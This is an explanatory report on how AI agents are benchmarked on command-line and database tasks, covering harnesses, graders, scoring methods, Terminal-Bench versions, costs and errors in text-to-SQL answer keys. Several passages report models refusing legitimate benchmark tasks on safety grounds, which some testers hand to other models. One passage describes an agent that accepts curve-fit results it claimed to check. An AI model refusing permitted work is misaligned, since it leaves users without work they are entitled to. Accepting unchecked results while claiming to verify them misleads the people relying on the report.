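# How well AI agents use command lines, databases, websites, desktops and robots

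## What is a tool-using agent, and how is its performance measured?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running a command, querying a database, clicking a button on a website or moving a robot's arm, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. A chatbot, by contrast, only answers with text. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained to produce text, and many such models also accept images. Programmers were early users, but agents have since reached a much wider public. Meta reported in October 2026 that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up its assistant, Muse, in its first six weeks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a reason to test agents on everyday errands.

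Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The same model's score can vary widely with how attempts are run and marked, so readers need to know something about both to interpret it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model first assembles a prompt containing the user's instruction, some facts about the computer and a list of tools the model may use. The model reads the prompt and writes either a closing message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder, and give up after ten seconds". The software runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt, and the model reads the whole prompt again. A single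 instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the duplicate photographs in a folder and keep one copy of each. The attempt might go like this:

1. The model requests a list of the files. Four hundred names come back, among them "beach.jpg" and "beach (1).jpg".
2. Similar names don't prove identical contents, so the model requests a command that computes a checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) for every file and prints the ones that match. Three pairs come back. "beach (1).jpg" is in none of them; it is a different picture.
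3. The model requests the deletion of one file from each pair. The computer prints nothing, which is normal when a deletion works.
4. The model requests the checksum command again, and this time there are no matches.
5. The model writes to the user that it has removed three files, and the loop ends.

An agent that relied on file names instead of checksums would have deleted a photograph the user wanted. A trajectory is the full record of the observations and actions in an attempt, and researchers read trajectories to find out where an attempt went wrong.

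The loop took its familiar form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model write out "thoughts" between its actions. *ReAct* built on work by Google researchers, who had fed observations back to a language model that planned for a robot. A thought adds to the text that the model reads before it acts again, but doesn't change the environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with actions alone.

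It is less clear why ReAct prompting worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, and finds that mixing thoughts with actions was not the cause. The dispute is about the role of the thoughts, not the cycle of action and observation, which Codex also uses.

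### What the harness does

The software around the model is called the harness. It passes observations to the model, carries out the tool calls and manages memory. Memory needs managing because a long attempt can fill the model's context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

Small design choices in a harness can determine whether an attempt succeeds. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared trajectories of the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses. The PI harness sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 attempts hung there because the final command never finished, so the model received no observation to react to. The OpenHands harness ends an attempt after several identical failures. It ended 55 attempts this way, 48 of them because the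 model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the text to be inserted. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi K3 after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

For this reason, a score measures a model and a harness together. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that the ranking of two models depended on the harness. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, but in PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

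Some of the difference between harnesses is chance, though. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged, which most comparisons don't do. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did simply rerunning the same combination. Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. Given how much results vary between runs, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, since Li and colleagues scored only one run per task. The 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain by chance.

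How much the harness matters also depends on which models are being compared. Koc and colleagues collected 84,600 attempts at 100 everyday tasks in November and December 2026. The typical gap between the best and worst model was 47.9 points, and between the best and worst harness 8.3 points. Among the five strongest models, however, the model gap was 7.9 points and the harness gap was 9.6. A better harness won't make up for a weak model, but among the strongest models the choice of harness matters about as much as the choice of model.

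Careful leaderboards therefore list each model together with its harness. In the May 2026 entries for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% in the benchmark's. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a 6-point gap on version 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

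### What agents observe and do

The loop is the same everywhere, but what goes into it and what comes out differ a great deal.

| Setting | Typical observation | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Text printed by the last command | A command |
| Database | Rows that match a query, or an error message | A query or change written in SQL, the standard database language |
| Website | The page's underlying structure as text, a screenshot, or both | Click, type, choose from a menu |
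| Desktop | A screenshot | Mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes |
| Robot | Camera images, often with the positions of the joints | Movements of the joints and gripper |

Command-line output is exact, but it can be too long. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave its agents a worked example in which a model is asked how many files a folder holds. The model lists the files, but the harness cuts the list short because it is too long. The model then has the computer count the files and gets a usable answer, 220.

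The designer of a web agent has to choose whether it works from a page's structure or from screenshots. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the structure can reveal the meaning of an element that is obscure on screen, while a screenshot preserves visual relationships that a text outline loses. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, working from the structure is fast but gives the agent a lot of text to process, while working from screenshots is slower but gives it less to process. Anthropic recommends using the structure to summarize a Wikipedia article and screenshots to find a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page structure is enormous.

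A desktop agent usually has to specify a point on the screen to click, and the screen may change between the screenshot and the click. Some agents have another way to act. The one in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, can also run commands on the same machine, so it can edit a file without opening the program a person would use. A score achieved with the help of commands doesn't measure quite the same skill as one achieved with the mouse alone.

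Robots differ most from this pattern. Their actions are continuous movements, and they get no error message when a cup slips out of the gripper. At best, the next camera image shows that it fell. A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns images and a written instruction directly into movements.

### How graders decide

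An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it did the job. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. So for many tasks the grader, meaning whatever decides if an attempt succeeded, ignores the message and checks the final state of the environment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder containing an instruction, a self-contained computer environment and a test script. The script for the duplicate-photograph task would check that the photograph folder contains one copy of every picture and nothing else. AgentBench grades database changes similarly, by comparing a checksum of the altered table with that of a correctly altered table.

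When the task is a question, the grader can compare the agent's reply with a reference answer, though it needs to tolerate some differences in format. For database questions, AgentBench treats "5", "5.0" and "+5" as the same number but otherwise requires an exact match.

Long tasks often have checkpoints, which are conditions that the grader tests separately. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop jobs, uses about 27 checkpoints per task and tests them all at the end, so an agent can do the work in any order.

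It is hard to write code that checks whether an edited image looks right or an email has a suitable tone. Many benchmarks therefore have a second AI model, called the model judge, grade such work against a list of criteria. Benchmarks vary widely in how much they use model judges. Model judging accounts for 11.5% of the total score in OSWorld 2.0, while ShellBench uses it for 90 of its 100 tasks. In ShellBench, the judge inspects the agent's work and marks each criterion true or false, one at a time.

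Developers still check model judges against human experts, and for some work the experts do the grading themselves. In GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts compare an agent's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. Every type of grader makes some mistakes. According to Anthropic, code graders are cheap and repeatable but reject good solutions that their authors didn't foresee, model judges are flexible but can vary from one run to the next, and human graders are slow and expensive.

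### Strict and partial scores

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that the grader accepts. It is an average, so it can hide an agent that succeeds at the same task on Monday and fails on Tuesday. For tasks with checkpoints there are two further measures. If an attempt at task *i* meets *c* of its *C* checkpoints, then

- the strict score for the task is 1 if *c* = *C*, and 0 otherwise;
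- the partial score for the task is *c*/*C*.

The benchmark reports the average of each over all its tasks.

In a hypothetical task, an agent has to file an expense claim. The task has ten checkpoints, including the right employee, the right date, the right amount, an attached receipt and a submitted claim. If the agent fills in everything correctly but never presses "Submit", the employee doesn't get paid. The agent has still met nine checkpoints, so its partial score is 90%, but its strict score is zero because it missed one.

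An agent with a high partial score can have almost any strict score up to that level. For example, an agent can average a 90% partial score over ten attempts by missing one of ten checkpoints each time, which gives a strict score of 0%, or by completing nine attempts perfectly and achieving nothing on the other, which gives a strict score of 90%. In the June 2026 results for OSWorld 2.0, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%.

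Partial scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because the formulas differ. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which sets tasks in a simulated software company, awards half the credit for progress and holds back the other half until every checkpoint is met:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (strict score)

The unsubmitted expense claim would get 45% under this rule if each checkpoint were worth the same. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) divides checkpoints into smaller steps and offers several ways to count them. If the missed checkpoint had four steps and the agent got three right, the attempt would score 90% by counting whole checkpoints and 97.5% by averaging the fraction of each checkpoint completed.

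The strict score is usually closer to what a user cares about, but it fails an attempt that misses even one unimportant checkpoint. One ShellBench task asks for a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and for the names of the files that determined the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. That omission would matter to an auditor, but not to most people looking for a restaurant.

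A human baseline, the result that people achieve on the same tasks, helps in judging how good an agent's score is. It can be well below 100%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, expert shoppers bought a product that met every requirement in 59.6% of cases, and Yao and colleagues' agent did so in 40.0%. On a looser measure, the share of desired features that the chosen product had, the experts scored 82.1% and the agent 66.6%. Some benchmarks instead report how long people take. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person about 1.6 hours, which shows the size of the task but not how often a person would get all of it right.

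### AgentBench, the first broad test

Before 2023, most agent benchmarks covered a single environment, often a game. AgentBench, by Liu and colleagues, covers eight: an operating system, a database, a store of linked facts, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, household chores in a text game, an online shop and general web browsing. They tested 27 models on 1,091 problems. In the operating-system tasks, an agent had eight turns to answer a question or change something on a Linux computer, and scripts then checked the answer or the state of the machine.

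GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, came first in six of the eight environments. It completed 78.0% of the household tasks, 42.4% of the operating-system tasks and 32.0% of the database tasks. The older GPT-3.5 did better on the database tasks, with 36.7%. In web browsing, GPT-4 got 29.0% of individual steps right. To combine these different scales, Liu and colleagues divided each score by the average for all models in that environment, so an overall score of 1 meant average performance. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall, while commercial models averaged 2.15 and openly available ones 0.51.

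The failures were often elementary. Across all models, 53.3% of database attempts ended because the output broke the required format, and 64.1% of household attempts ended with an action that the game didn't allow. With the store of linked facts, 67.9% of attempts ran out of turns or fell into repetition. Liu and colleagues blamed weak long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following. The harness also contributed to the database failures, because it didn't let the model retry after a badly formatted reply. A current harness would normally return an error and let the model correct itself.

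Later results loosely fit that reading. *AgentRL* (2025) converted several AgentBench environments to structured tool calls and reported that Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 70.1% on the database tasks. This is more than double GPT-4's score, although the conversion means the two scores are not directly comparable. On the operating-system tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 45.3%, barely above GPT-4's result two years earlier.

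## How well do agents work through a command line?

AgentBench gave agents eight turns to complete a task on a Linux computer. By August 2026 the leading command-line benchmark, Terminal-Bench, allowed eight hours, and by October the best agent completed almost two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks. A group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched Terminal-Bench in May 2025. They have since replaced or revised the tasks so often that a score means little without the benchmark's version number.

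### Why a command line suits a language model

A shell is the program that reads a typed command, runs it and prints the result. Its input and output are text, which language models handle better than anything else, and the Terminal-Bench team listed this first among its reasons for testing agents in a shell. A shell also gives fine control over the computer, and it runs easily inside a container, a sealed-off environment that keeps a mistaken command from affecting anything important.

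Shell programs tend to be small, and one program's output can feed the next. For example, four of them can be chained to find which visitor made the most requests to a website. The first pulls the visitors' addresses out of a log, the second sorts them, the third counts the repeats and the fourth puts the largest count on top. An agent can write the whole chain as one line. If it misspells the log's name, the shell prints that no such file exists, and the model can read the error and correct the name.

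Many programs also print their own instructions. One early Terminal-Bench task required using a custom encryption program, so the agent couldn't rely on remembering how it worked. The agent ran the program with the "--help" option, read the instructions and completed the task.

Other programs, such as the text editor nano, fit the pattern badly because they take over the whole terminal window and respond to individual keystrokes. In another early task, an agent running GPT-4.1 had to build the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. It chose to install nano, couldn't use it properly, and gave up instead of trying a different tool.

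That agent used Terminus, the benchmark's own harness, which gives the model only a terminal window. Its successor, Terminus 2, works in much the same way. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes it as sending the model's keystrokes to a session that stays open, so a program started in one step can still be running in the next.

### One task from start to finish

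Each Terminal-Bench task comes with an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution. The reference solution proves that the task is possible, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a demonstration of one valid approach.

Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* reproduces the instruction for a task from laboratory physics. The agent gets a file containing a Raman spectrum of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The spectrum records how strongly the material scatters laser light at different wavelengths. The agent has to fit a curve to each of two well-known peaks, called G and 2D, and save each peak's position, width, height and background level in "results.json".

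The task is difficult because the file lists wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually give the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers, the number of waves per centimetre. An agent that looks for the G peak at its usual wavenumber without converting the units will search the wrong part of the spectrum.

In an attempt that the Terminal-Bench team described in 2025, an agent ran curve-fitting commands based on a false assumption. The software still returned numbers, because it can fit a curve to almost anything, but some heights were negative and some widths were enormous. The agent wrote that it was checking whether the results made sense, and then accepted them. Readable errors didn't help because a shell reports commands that crash, and these ran without crashing.

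The Raman task stayed hard for a long time. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) analyzed 10,947 attempts by 27 combinations of model and harness. Of the 123 attempts at the Raman task, 10 passed, 78 finished but failed the tests, and 35 stopped with an error, which in this data nearly always means that time ran out.

### Five versions in fifteen months

Terminal-Bench 1.0 had 80 tasks, some of them unstable. One required agents to get a video from YouTube, which kept changing its defenses against bots, so a method that worked one day could fail the next. Problems like this led to version 2.0, a set of 89 tasks released in November 2025 (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reported in *Terminal-Bench* that the best models and harnesses of the time scored under 65% on version 2.0.

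By February 2026, the top score in Willison's data was 77.3%, for GPT-5.3-Codex in a harness called Droid. Even the weaker systems did well on some tasks. Agents recovered leaked data from the history of a code project in 121 of 123 attempts, and modernized a program written in COBOL, an old business programming language, in 119. But only 3 attempts succeeded at outlining cells in microscope images and 6 at installing Windows 3.11, and none compiled the video game Doom for MIPS, a family of processors.

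Not all of these failures show a lack of skill. About 15% of the attempts hit a time limit, including 109 of the 123 at Doom, and an agent that ran out of time may have been lost or just slow. In May 2026 the team released version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks. Eight of those had allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that no task was unsolved after the repairs.

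Terminal-Bench 2.1 soon became too easy to distinguish the best models. In October, the top four models scored between 85.0% and 87.6% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a ranking by an independent testing company. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%.

Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 tasks in seven domains. Many are longer than earlier tasks, and they go well beyond ordinary programming. An agent may have to produce a chip design, a formal proof, a musical score or a three-dimensional model of a machine part. The Terminal-Bench team ran several models on both this version and the previous one. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists results for the same models on the next version.

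| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

Fable 5 completed five in six tasks in version 2.1 of the benchmark but only one in three in version 3.0, a drop of 50 points, because the team deliberately chose harder tasks for the new version. The drop shows how narrow the agent's earlier success was. The harder tasks also separated models that had scored similarly, with Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 growing from 4.9 points to 12.7.

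Version 4.0 followed in August and is mostly a maintenance release. The Terminal-Bench team changes the first digit whenever old scores stop being comparable and every agent has to run again. The team removed eight tasks, leaving 66. Two had become too easy, two made models refuse on safety grounds, two had publicly available solutions, and two had defects or compatibility problems that the team couldn't fix. The team repaired another 19 tasks, recalculated how much memory and processing power each task needs, and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely or never reach.

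These changes alone moved Fable 5's score up by almost 11 points and Sonnet 5's down by 2. Some of that movement is chance, since the margins of error on the version 4.0 scores are around 3 or 4 points. Neither the rise in Fable 5's score nor the earlier fall reflects a change in AI ability.

Newer models have scored much higher on the same version of the test. On version 4.0, using the Claude Code harness, Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) scored 23.6%, Opus 5 (July) 53.9% and Opus 5.5 (September) 64.8%. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol (June) scored 37.3% in the Codex harness, and GPT-6 Astra (September) scored 58.2%. The tasks have been public since the summer, so the newest models could have benefited from some familiarity with them, but Opus's gain of 41 points in four months is very large.

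OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported slightly different figures that September, 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI's table lists Astra at 58.2% and Fable 5.1 at 57.9%. Given the margins, neither pair of scores shows that one model is better than the other.

The newest models are missing from this comparison. Anthropic's page for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November, has no Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't appear to have a public score on any version of the benchmark. Snorkel AI already lists a version 4.1.

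### Scientific work

Fable 5.2 does have a score on a sister benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science. Working scientists proposed its tasks from their own research, such as reconstructing an image, calibrating a sensor or proving a theorem. Reviewers approved 464 of the 920 proposals, and 70 were included in the first release in August 2026. The Terminal-Bench team says that reviewers rejected tasks the best systems could already solve easily, so low initial scores were partly by design. Opus 5 scored highest with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Fable 5 with 21.4%.

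The best score on this test, which was designed to be too hard for the strongest models, rose from under a third to nearly three-quarters in about three months. In September OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* lists the same model at 68.1%. In November Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

Results for Fable 5.1 are less consistent. Anthropic and OpenAI both report 52.6%, but Snorkel AI reports 40%. One possible reason is that testers treat refusals differently. Fable models decline many requests that touch on biology or computer security, and a tester can let another model step in. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from two older Claude models, and 79.0% when Vals AI counted every task on which they had helped as a failure. The second figure might matter more to a user whose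 work sets off the safeguards.

### Cost, tokens and steps

One agent can cost several times as much to run as another with nearly the same score. Snorkel AI publishes the total cost of each run of version 4.0, along with the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model | Score | Tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
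| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 19.4 billion | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 2.7 billion | $6,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | 3.9 billion | $100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1 are tied at about 58%. Averaged over the 66 tasks, including repeated attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $9 per task, Astra $50 and Fable 5.1 $94. Fable 5.1 cost more than Astra because it used more tokens, as both cost a little over $2 per million tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol used as many tokens as Astra but cost only about 40 cents per million.

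All of these averages are far below the list price of $10 per million input tokens for Astra and Fable 5.1. This is probably because the model rereads its prompt after every command in the agent loop, and developers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. Most of the billions of tokens probably come from rereading the same trajectories.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how many steps they take. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored less than a point apart, but Sol took more actions and wrote less text. GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8, tied at about 21%, differed in the same way. Sol's run used about half as many tokens as Fable 5's and cost about 40% less. On Terminal-Bench Science, Fable 5 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Sol for a similar score, but its run cost $14,200 against Sol's $4,200. Using fewer tokens therefore doesn't always make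 a run cheaper, and a model that is economical on one kind of work may not be on another.

Spending more on a weak model doesn't make up for its weakness. Sonnet 5 cost the most of any model in the table but scored below GPT-6 Luna, which cost about a hundredth as much.

The easier tasks of version 2.1 are cheap for every leading model, but costs still differ widely. Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 cost $3.07 per task, about six times as much as Opus 5.5 at $0.50, and that Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher. Astra was the fastest of the leading models, at about four and a half minutes per task.

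### What agents do well and what they still fail

Agents are now good at self-contained tasks with a clear end point, such as repairing a project's version history, setting up a web server's logs or translating old code. They usually finish quickly. In Willison's data from February 2026, successful attempts took seven minutes on average, and models have improved a lot since.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks often differ from what developers really do, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to low scores, since few people need Windows 3.11 installed or Doom compiled for an unusual processor. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 everyday tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, at a total cost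 of $75 and $120 respectively. Fable 5.1 solved all but one of the tasks at least once. The test covers only one toolkit and a short list of tasks, but it suggests that the best agents are, if anything, better at routine work than their scores on version 4.0 imply.

Agents do much worse at larger changes to existing software. On SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files of an open-source project, the best score on Snorkel AI's list is 16.6%, for Opus 5.5. Agents can also struggle to build software from its parts, because the right versions of many components have to work together. Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* found that Fable 5.1 trailed Opus 5 mainly on these tasks and on those that rely most on the terminal, although the company warns that its categories are small.

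Some of the remaining failures have little to do with the command line. With an eight-hour limit, the best models now rarely time out. According to the Terminal-Bench team, most of the errors that still cut attempts short on version 4.0 are refusals and replies that exceed the model's maximum length. Anthropic or OpenAI could prevent many of these by changing a safeguard or a setting. The other failures are harder to fix, because the agent finished its work in time but got it wrong.

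## Can agents query and change databases correctly?

When a program crashes at the command line, the agent sees an error, but a database query that retrieves the wrong data usually runs normally and returns a tidy table of numbers. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, calls such failures silent because nothing in the output shows that the conclusion is unsupported.

Agents' accuracy depends heavily on the test. The leading system on one hard benchmark matches 90% of the reference answers. On another, where the agent first has to find out what the user means, the best published score is 17%. Auditors found mistakes in more than half of the questions they checked from two well-known benchmarks, so even the high scores should be interpreted with some care.

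### From a question to a query

Most business databases store data in tables, which programs read or change with SQL. The schema lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question, such as "How much did Turkish customers spend in March?", into an SQL query that answers it.

Early text-to-SQL systems gave a model the question and the database schema, but none of the data, and used the query it wrote. If the query counted customers whose country was "Turkey" and the database stored the country as "TR", the result was zero.

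A current agent can inspect the database before writing a query. It reads the schema and picks out the tables for customers and orders. Then it requests a few rows from each and learns that countries are two-letter codes and amounts are in cents. It drafts a query and runs it. If the query fails because both tables have a column called "date", the agent can easily fix it. If the result is empty, the agent might check how the dates are written. It submits the query once the result looks reasonable.

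Large databases need more preparation because a schema with thousands of columns can be too long for the prompt. *ReFoRCE*, an agent for such databases, shortens the schema by grouping tables with similar names. It also explores the columns, refines its queries and looks for agreement among its candidate answers.

How much this helps varies. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) lists six models that wrote a single query unaided and also worked as agents in the OpenHands harness. These are the results as of March 2026:

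| Model | One query, unaided | Agent in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.5% | 39.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 25.5% | 24.0% |

Three of the models gained 6 to 9 points from working as agents, but Opus 4.6 gained only 2 and GLM 4.7 did slightly worse. The databases in these tests are small enough to describe in a prompt, so agents may have little left to discover. Exploration seems to matter more in Spider 2.0-Snow, where databases often have over 1,000 columns. According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, GPT-4o scored 2.2% there with DAIL-SQL, an older method that doesn't explore, and 13.0% in the benchmark's own agent harness.

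Exploring the database also costs more. BIRD Team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 6 cents per task when it wrote the query directly, and 89 cents when it worked as an agent that started with the full schema and documentation in its prompt.

### A query that runs can still be wrong

Benchmarks usually mark queries by execution accuracy. The grader runs the agent's query and a reference query on the same database, and accepts the agent's query if the results match:

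execution accuracy = (questions on which the two results match) / (all questions)

*EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark built from company data, uses this measure because two queries can be worded differently but mean the same thing. Comparing their text would reject many correct answers.

The weakness of execution accuracy is easiest to see in an example. A shop has one order, for $100, and the customer paid for it in two instalments. A manager asks for the total revenue from paid orders. The agent joins the orders table to the payments table, which means that it matches every payment to its order:

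| Order | Order total | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $100 | $60 |
| 17 | $100 | $40 |

The order now appears twice, so when the agent adds up the order totals it gets $200. The query ran without an error, and in a shop with thousands of orders, someone might mistake the inflated figure for a good month's sales. The agent would have got the right answer by adding up the payments or by counting each order once.

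If every order in the benchmark's test database has exactly one payment, the faulty query and the correct one return the same total, and the grader accepts both.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a real case of this in a question that asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text. Sorting text puts "11:00" before "2:05", because 1 comes before 2, so a query that sorts the times this way can pick the wrong driver. The original data didn't expose the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added an eleven-minute lap that did. Of the 100 questions they corrected or checked in this part of their study, six needed a change to the data so that a wrong query would fail.

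An agent can also misread a correct result. In one of Zhang's examples, a database finds 343 matching accounts but returns only the first 100 rows. An agent that counts the rows will report 100. Zhang proposes that the database send the true total along with the rows, and that a program check the agent's claim against it. This catches errors caused by missing rows, but no check inside the database can show that the agent understood the question.

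### What the main benchmarks measure

Spider, released in 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, according to *GROUND* (2026). It tests whether a system can handle databases it hasn't seen before. Strong systems now do well on it. An agent running o1-preview, a 2024 model, solved 91.2% of it.

BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 question-query pairs and 95 larger databases, whose values are often as messy as in the original sources. Many questions come with a hint about the subject, for example that only the owner of an account can take out a loan. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. GPT-4 scored 54.89% in July 2023. Google's Gemini-SQL2 has the best score from 2026, 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5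 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. All three models are older than the strongest current ones.

Spider 2.0 is closer to the work of a data analyst. Its databases come from real applications, many of them run on cloud systems, and a solution can take more than 100 lines of SQL. In 2024, *Spider 2.0* reported that the o1-preview agent, which had nearly mastered the first Spider, solved only 21.3% of the new tasks. By May 2026, a system called Native mini had reached 90.31% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, and four other systems had scored above 80%.

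Much of this progress comes from better harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on XLANG Lab's leaderboard range from 25.8% in the benchmark's own harness to 61.4% in WindAgent, a harness built by the Chinese company Meituan. This 35.6-point gap is far larger than the typical gap of 8.3 points between harnesses in ShellBench.

Some of the progress may also come from developers tuning their agents to the test. XLANG Lab released the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems. A developer who can see which questions an agent fails can keep adjusting it until it passes them.

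Spider 2.0-DBT, a benchmark of 68 tasks, is a similar case. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, describes the work as reading a data project, finding what is broken, writing the missing parts and running the code to check them. *AutoFyn*, a system that builds and improves agents automatically, used the benchmark's case-by-case results as feedback in each round. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that the resulting agent took first place. The engineering is impressive, but the ranking is weak evidence of how the agent would do on another company's project.

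LiveSQLBench guards against this by adding new databases and keeping part of each release hidden. It also changes some business rules between releases, so an agent that has memorized an old rule will get the answer wrong. It has three versions, with 270, 600 and 480 tasks, and the databases in the largest have around 1,000 columns each. The top score of 41.6% covers the two smaller versions. All the models tested came out by the end of February 2026, so current ones could do much better.

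The questions in all these tests are supposed to be clear. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes tasks from LiveSQLBench and makes them vague on purpose. A request might include the term "urgent care" without defining it, and the agent has to ask a simulated user what it means. Each question and each query uses up part of a fixed budget. If the agent gets the first part right, the user follows up with a second request that builds on it.

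GPT-5 did best of seven models in October 2025, completing both parts in 17.0% of the 600 tasks. In a more scripted version of the conversation, it completed only 8.7%. Huo and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 could write the SQL but was poor at finding out what the user wanted. When they gave it the clarifications two other models had obtained, its score improved significantly.

The seven models also used 61% of their actions to submit queries or ask the user questions. These two actions used more resources than any others available, yet the models took them more often than they read the schema or the business definitions.

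### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and Zhu focused mainly on the reference queries. They built an agent that tests each query piece by piece against the database, and SQL experts then made every final decision. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of the same BIRD questions had found errors in about 32%.

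Some of the mistakes are simple slips. One Spider 2.0-Snow query swaps latitude and longitude, so it reports the weather for the wrong place. Another group of queries leaves out nearly all of the last day in a date range. The query for a BIRD question about grades 1 to 12 also counts kindergarten. The most common problem in both benchmarks is that the annotators misunderstood the data or the schema, which happened in about 58% of the faulty questions. In four of the Spider 2.0-Snow queries, they duplicated rows much as the agent did in the $200 example.

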